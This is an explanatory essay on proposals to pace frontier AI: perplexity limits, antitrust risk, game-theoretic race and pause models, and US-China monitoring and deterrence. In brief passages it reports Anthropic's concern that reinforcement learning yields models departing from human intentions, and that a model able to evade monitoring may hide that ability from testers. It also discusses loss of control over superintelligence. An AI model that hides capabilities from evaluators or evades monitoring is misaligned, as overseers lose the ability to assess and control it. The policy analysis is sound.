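By the autumn of 2026, leaders of both companies wanted a shared limit. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company that is ahead has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, as the United States did when it proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964. This interest gives rivals a reason to examine the terms closely, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

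On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

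They did suggest what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity the week before. A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its loss L and perplexity are

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and **perplexity = e^L**.

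A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower perplexity, so under a limit, companies would promise not to go below a set value.

The measure leaves out the second stage of training, called reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind the first of them. They compare four OpenAI models on a combined score of capability:

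| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

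Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could, with almost no sacrifice, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a company trains a model with a perplexity of 8 to give one correct token in a hundred a probability of one in a billion. The model's perplexity rises to about 9.6, though it may be nearly as useful as before.

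The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

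Outsiders could check compliance with the 1922 naval limits from the shore. Perplexity is a more precise measure than tonnage, but outsiders cannot measure it without access to the model from before the second stage. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of texts to test every company's models. To detect companies gaming the test, though, auditors might have to inspect training data and algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. AI companies therefore face the same conflict between transparency and security that kept inspectors away from armies and air forces.

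Kaplan's additional measures would cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but some would be harder to check. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring may also hide that ability from its testers.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause without using them. Someone could steal these methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up quickly with where it would otherwise have been. The longer the agreement lasted, the more a company would gain by breaking it, and the higher the chance of detection would have to be to deter it. Larsen and colleagues recommend limiting research into better algorithms too. They still favour the perplexity limit as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would buy time and the companies could improve it later.

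### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to limit what they build may also be breaking the law. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back, because such agreements usually hurt customers. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

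Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the common limits individually. The suit treats parallel public statements as evidence of an agreement, so this may not be safer than a joint contract. Even if the suit fails, the risk of more suits may discourage the kind of talk that greatly reduced arming in Khan's experiment. Punishing a company that cheats could be riskier still, because competitors who jointly refuse to deal with another company may be accused of an illegal boycott. A government could remove much of this risk by setting the limit itself or authorizing the talks, but it would then need to make sure the companies didn't also use the talks to protect their profits.

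### Trading safety for speed

OpenAI accepted that publishing its perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Pachocki argued that the need for shared safety measures mattered more (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early game-theoretic model of an AI race, shows why the disclosure could also affect how much risk those competitors take.

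In their model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and s is the probability that this AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When m is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

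Suppose first that there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that adds a tiny amount x to its safety gains x in the half of cases where it wins. But it also becomes less likely to win, by x/m, and losing to the rival costs it es. These effects balance when x/2 = esx/m, so both teams choose

s = m/(2e), or full safety if this is above 1.

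Now suppose that both know everything, and that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It will want to do so if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is what it gets by letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader can choose no more than

**s = Δ/e,** again up to a maximum of 1.

The leader uses its lead to work on safety, much as Anthropic promises in its first new commitment. If the two are level, neither has a lead to use, and both race without safety precautions.

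The remaining possibility is that each team knows its own capability but not the other's. Each then does best to choose c/(1 + e), up to 1. For two teams with e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill, m | Neither knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

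Information is dangerous here because a team that has it can see when cutting corners will change the result. A team that knows nothing must weigh a sure loss of safety against a small average improvement in its chances of winning. The risk also rises with the number of teams. With five teams and m = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if no team knows anything and 83 percent if every team knows everything.

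Companies know roughly how capable their own models are, so the last two columns are the ones to compare when deciding whether to publish. Disclosure has a smaller effect there, and it can even lower the risk. If m is 1 and enmity is only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both know everything, because some leading teams learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

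*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also qualifies the warning about information. In its more general model, whether knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger depends on the kind of race, including how much a lead in performance determines who wins. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, summarizes the argument that openness about safety methods is probably helpful, while openness about source code or capabilities could intensify competition. A company that shares a better safeguard makes it easier for its rivals to be careful, without telling them how close they are to winning.

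### Commitments backed by sanctions

Teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose their level of safety once and cannot make promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory and allows for both repeated choices and promises. Teams in such a model tend to copy whichever strategies have been earning the most, rather than work out the best one, so successful strategies spread.

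Two teams race towards a large prize over many rounds. A safe team moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one at a higher speed, v. An unsafe team that wins loses everything with probability r because of a disaster. If the prize is so large that other costs and benefits hardly matter, and is worth 1 per round to a safe team that wins it alone, the payoffs to the team choosing the row are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
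|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | v(1−r) | v(1−r)/2 |

Both teams are better off safe than unsafe if v(1−r) is below 1, or equivalently if r, the risk of disaster, is above 1 − 1/v. But unsafe conduct tends to spread as long as it earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which it does when r is below 1 − 1/(3v). Between these two values, imitation leads teams to an outcome worse for all of them. If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster (v = 1.5), this happens when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent.

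The problem is a prisoner's dilemma for most of that range. At a risk of 50 percent, a team facing a safe rival gets 0.75 by being unsafe and 0.5 by being safe. Above a risk of 67 percent, the problem becomes a stag hunt. At 70 percent, a team should choose safety if it is at least 82 percent sure that its rival will.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues then let teams in their model agree beforehand to be safe. An agreement takes effect only if both teams accept it. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment, but teams that wanted an agreement will then take risks against it too. If a team agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. In one version, punishment cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punishing partner's from 1 to 0.7. The honest team is then faster, so cheating no longer wins the race.

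"Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development" finds that voluntary commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races it studies. Punishing every unsafe team does worse, because it also slows teams whose risks are small enough to be worth taking. Voluntary agreements avoid this without requiring a regulator to know the exact risk in advance.

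That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that only the team that took the risk loses its winnings in a disaster. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, everyone loses. If an unsafe AI could harm people outside the race, a risk that looks acceptable to the teams might be far too high for everyone else, and letting teams opt out would be a serious weakness.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was closest to a strategy of being safe whatever others do, which earns nothing against an unsafe rival in this model. Its 2026 commitments are closer to a strategy of being safe only when others are. Neither includes a penalty for a company that promises safety and cheats. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest penalties that companies could impose on each other, such as refusing to share knowledge with a cheater, damaging its reputation so that it cannot recruit, or even launching cyberattacks against it.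 Refusing to share knowledge could bring an antitrust suit, and launching cyberattacks is a crime. Damaging a cheater's reputation is the most realistic of the three, but it requires other companies to learn about the violation, which they always do in this model.

An outside institution could impose penalties without exposing the companies to those legal risks. It would need access to their models, the power to slow a violator down, and authority over every serious competitor. No national regulator has that authority while some competitors are in other countries.

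## A proposed pause in AI development between two great powers

Two governments acting together might come close to the authority over AI developers that no national regulator has. The United States and China are the most likely places for far more capable AI to be built, and together they have power over the few factories that make the chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments use this power jointly. They agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task), pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot stop superintelligence for good but can delay it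 until the world is ready.

In Plan A, the American government makes only good decisions, but China is meant to act in its own interest. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of the contributors, gives two reasons why China might sign. China shares many of America's worries about AI, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Since neither side trusts the other, the terms have to be good for each even if the other cheats as much as it can. Whether such terms exist depends first on how much a country would gain by racing while its rival held back.

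### Which game the two countries are playing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two identical countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Exactly one country will succeed. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

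Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), and costs it c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, then g is 1.6. The payoffs to one country are:

| Shared cost c | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 |

When c is 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when c is 2 they are in a stag hunt. Even in a stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too, because the shared cost will fall on both countries anyway. Holding back is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will hold back is above g/c, which is 80 percent when c is 2 and 20 percent when c is 8.

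In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race would be very dangerous for both powers. They start from the belief, held by advocates of an American race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project's data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower would be as dangerous to its maker as to anyone else. And even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could override democratic government at home. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

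In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone, but the game they describe requires the reverse.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 percent sure that its rival will too, and they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

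Another example requires much more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Restraint would become the better choice only if an agreement brought the chance of China building below 10 percent. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which would make building less attractive, but it shows how much the necessary trust can vary with the estimated probabilities.

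Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Two equal states will each pause, if the other does, when

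**C ≥ W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1.**

Here σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, the extra speed from cutting corners is likely to decide the race. A separate formula gives the value of C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

| Assumptions about two equal states | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
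| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values in each row, the states are in a stag hunt. In the top row, a catastrophe need only be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, which is a low threshold for an event that might kill everyone.

Unequal states may have a different problem, one that inspection would not solve. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1 again, suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced. Racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the follower races and the leader pauses even if it knows this, because joining in would add more danger than it was worth.

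### The payoff in dispute

These papers disagree more about the value of racing while a rival holds back than about game theory. Racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint unless the added risk of a shared disaster outweighs the better odds of winning. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on Roussel and colleagues' paper, points out that critics of a pause usually assume, without saying so, that the risk is too small to outweigh those odds.

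The RAND work is more conditional than its titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will accelerate as long as both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk, and that their incentives would change if they came to agree that the risk is greater. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both countries sabotage each other. Root then considers repeated play, decisive new weapons and the option of striking first, all of which make matters worse. The two countries might cooperate only if the risk of a catastrophe for everyone accumulates.

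There is little direct evidence of how either government ranks these outcomes. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. These show rising concern, mostly in the West, but not that Washington, let alone Beijing, fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest otherwise.

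How much of an advantage AGI would give the winner is also uncertain. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, the winner would gain less and restraint would be easier, but Katzke and Futerman's starting premise would no longer hold. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders' beliefs matter more. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons may still attack.

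Time could matter as much as the prize. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and the countries earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. If C is now the return per round when both hold back, and F the return from accelerating alone, restraint holds without any threat of punishment when

[(1−p)/p] × (g − c) < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, g − c is 0.6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint has to yield only 0.07 more per round than accelerating. At a 50 percent chance it has to yield 0.6 more, and at 90 percent, 5.4 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, since a country that develops AI faster could well earn more from it even before AGI arrives, and restraint would then yield less per round than accelerating.

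### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan assumes the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma, the harder case for a pause, and asks whether monitoring could still make an agreement work. That depends on the response window, which depends on how fast a cheating follower could catch up.

The follower in the main example is six months behind. It advances by its own research, at a rate a, and by copying, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

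**T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ** months.

Copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Suppose copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader halts. If the follower kept its initial speed, it would close the gap in six months, but it slows down and needs 12. With only its own research, it would need about 29 months. Gan's full simulation, in which research also speeds up as computing power and AI improve, gives the same 12 months.

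A leader that paused alone would have to restart within a year or lose its lead. A mutual pause could last longer, leaving more time for safety research. In the simulation, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. These figures rely on the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk in one country alone. They also assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

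### The four payoffs

The agreement game assumes a lower risk of catastrophe than the simulation. The risk is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

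| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but that depends on the assumed 20 percent risk from a lone breakout. If that risk were above 34 percent, breaking out would yield less than 2.5 and the countries would be in a stag hunt. In this example, the whole dispute between the RAND authors and Katzke and Futerman could therefore depend on a difference of 14 percentage points in a risk that nobody can measure.

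### What monitoring has to achieve

Suppose the two countries agree on monitoring that would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of a discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If discovery comes in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. A country keeps the agreement if

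3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives the deterrence bound:

**m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.**

With a window of 12 months, the detection rate m must be at least 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation and would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails.

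Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than stopping one. With just enough monitoring to deter a breakout, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The countries would need six times as much monitoring to cut that to 10 percent.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will sign unless it still gets at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. The gain from cooperation is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, about 0.056. Even at that rate, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. The agreement also depends heavily on each country estimating the other's payoffs correctly. If a successful breakout were worth 4.2 to the follower instead of 3.2, deterrence would need a 53 percent chance of timely discovery, and monitoring that good would use up more than the gain from cooperation.

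Discovery also deters only if the victim will really restart. In the example it will, since racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6.

### Why the response window shrinks

During Gan's pause, companies keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows less than proportionally, doubling every year at any given level of capability. A country that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

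| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Inspectors need a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating in time throughout the pause, but the time they have keeps shrinking. By month 24, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than a race. The limit comes when the monitoring needed to deter cheating equals the most the countries will accept, at a window of 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9.

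A treaty that set one detection deadline for the whole pause could fail without anyone noticing. At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so detecting a violation within ten months is soon enough. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months, and inspectors who took ten months would report the violation after the leader had lost its lead.

### What would move the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
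|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, and they never have more than 12. At half the cost, they need only 3.4 months, and the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater could not catch up before the leader was due to restart, so the game no longer applies.

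A pause is safer if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, lowering it to 6.8 percent and raising the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries more to spend on monitoring.

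More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement unless monitoring is cheaper. This seems to favour American export controls on chips, which slow China's research and lengthen the time to respond. But a country that expects to lose the race has less reason to pay for monitoring and more reason to gamble on a breakout. If the leader could expect 60 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, cooperation would last only until month 2.9. Gan's model treats the two effects separately, so it cannot show which would be stronger.

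### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates change a great deal under other plausible risks, and a pause can be hard to keep if racing is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. With the simulation's own figures, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4. If full-speed development has a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

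The model also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes it, but a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first. The window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because its holder could use it to attack. Gan also fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

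Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. If they raised one every hundred months on average, and any alarm ended the agreement, it would have a 17 percent chance of ending before month 18.9 even if both countries complied. The cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the risk that inspections expose the inspected country to attack. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, as in the simpler repeated game, so both governments could sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and still cheat.

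Plan A's pause would last five years, far beyond any date in the table, but the two pauses are not directly comparable. Gan's pause starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, well before AI reaches the level of top human experts, where Plan A stops. Gan's cheater can also use its whole normal research programme, while Plan A would put nearly all of each country's chips where the other could watch them.

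### What inspectors could check

Chips are the natural thing to count because training a powerful model takes a huge number of calculations. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion operations a second can do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore estimate the most computation it could have used for training, without seeing any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, sets its training limits in operations for this reason. It would verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

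Finding the chips is the easier part of the task, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, mostly in Taiwan, the United States and China. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces and are visible in satellite images. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, using sales records for those outside the largest data centres. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres that both could audit.

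Such tracing would both raise the chance of discovery and limit what a cheater could do. In Gan's model, a follower left with 1.5 percent of its computing power would do its own research at about an eighth of the normal speed. By the simple catch-up formula, it would then need about 26 months, instead of 12, to catch up with a halted leader. The true figure is probably higher, since copying also takes chips.

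Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The same essay puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, so neither government could now be sure what the other was training in a data centre it had located. A pause that allows serving customers and safety research would make monitoring harder still, because both use the same chips as the forbidden work. To verify matched safety research, inspectors would have to be able to distinguish it from other work.

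No one can yet reliably check how dangerous an AI model is. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. AI has no equivalent test that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm. Researchers can partly trace how a model works inside, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

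Limits on military AI also face political barriers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify some kinds of agreement, but expects severe resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe extend their earlier argument about military AI to AI in general, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks.

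Katzke and Futerman accept that limits on AI in general would probably fail. They think a ban on superintelligence alone could succeed, because building it would require enormous data centres and no army or economy would yet depend on it. A government could protect its secrets by keeping military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit. This is a fair reply as long as the most dangerous training needs a giant site, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or to use far fewer chips.

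Better methods would also make hidden chips more dangerous. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, after six years the untraced 1.5 percent could train what the country's entire stock could have trained at the start. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, and estimates that a secret programme of that size would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It still wants to finish the work planned for the pause before then, because inspectors would have nothing conspicuous to look for once AI development no longer needed giant data centres.

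## Promises from an agent that is becoming stronger than its rivals

Even perfect monitoring would show each rival only what the other is doing now, not how it will behave in ten years, when one of them may be far stronger. A rising power can honestly promise restraint today and still have good reason to break the promise later, when nobody can punish it. A rival that foresees this may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

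### Why a declining state may attack first

Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this can happen even when two states know everything about each other's strength and aims. In Powell's (2006) version, two states divide goods worth 1 in every round. A war permanently destroys part of the goods, and the winner keeps the rest forever.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the goods and that both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so that the goods are worth 10 over the whole future. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and a 70 percent chance from the next round on. If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6, and the rising state can expect 2.4. Both would do better to divide the goods 65 to 35 for ever, which would give the declining state 6.5 and the rising state 3.5.

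The rising state would not keep to that deal, because from the next round on it could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per round by fighting, which is more than the 0.35 it would get under the deal. The most it can credibly offer the declining state is all of the goods in this round and 0.44 in each later round. That offer is worth only 4.96 to the declining state, so the declining state attacks.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. Reassurance about the rival's motives does not help, because the declining state does not doubt them. Before 1914, Russia might have wished to promise that it would not press its growing strength in the Balkans, but Austria-Hungary and Germany could not have enforced such a promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing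 to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia.

Whether a deal is possible depends on the size and speed of the shift. In the example, peace can hold if the rising state's chance of winning will grow to no more than 61 percent, or if it takes three rounds instead of one to reach 70 percent. In the second case, the rising state can give up everything for three rounds, which makes peace worth 5.9 to its rival. For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is that the chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1−d), where d is the share that war destroys. If d is a fifth, that is 25 percentage points.

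Powell finds the same condition behind two other causes of war. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. If striking first instead of second adds more than 25 percentage points to a state's chance of winning, no division of the goods is safe. The other cause is a concession that shifts power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to the Winter War. By Powell's condition, though, this explanation works only if the islands would have changed the odds of winning a great deal or war was going to destroy very little.

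A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. If the rising state in the example could cap its chance of winning at 60 percent, it would get at least 4.3 in peace instead of 2.4 in war. Under an old diplomatic custom, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom as a limit of this kind.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

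Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. They consider an extreme shift in power, in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let it get its way in every field, even to the point of destroying other countries, and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might start a war to prevent it.

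Patell and Guest turn to costly signals because words alone are cheap talk. A costly signal normally reveals something about its sender, because a sender of another type would lose too much by sending it. Patell and Guest also include costs that change what the sender will want to do later. They distinguish four kinds of cost by when the state bears it and whether it depends on the state's conduct.

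| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
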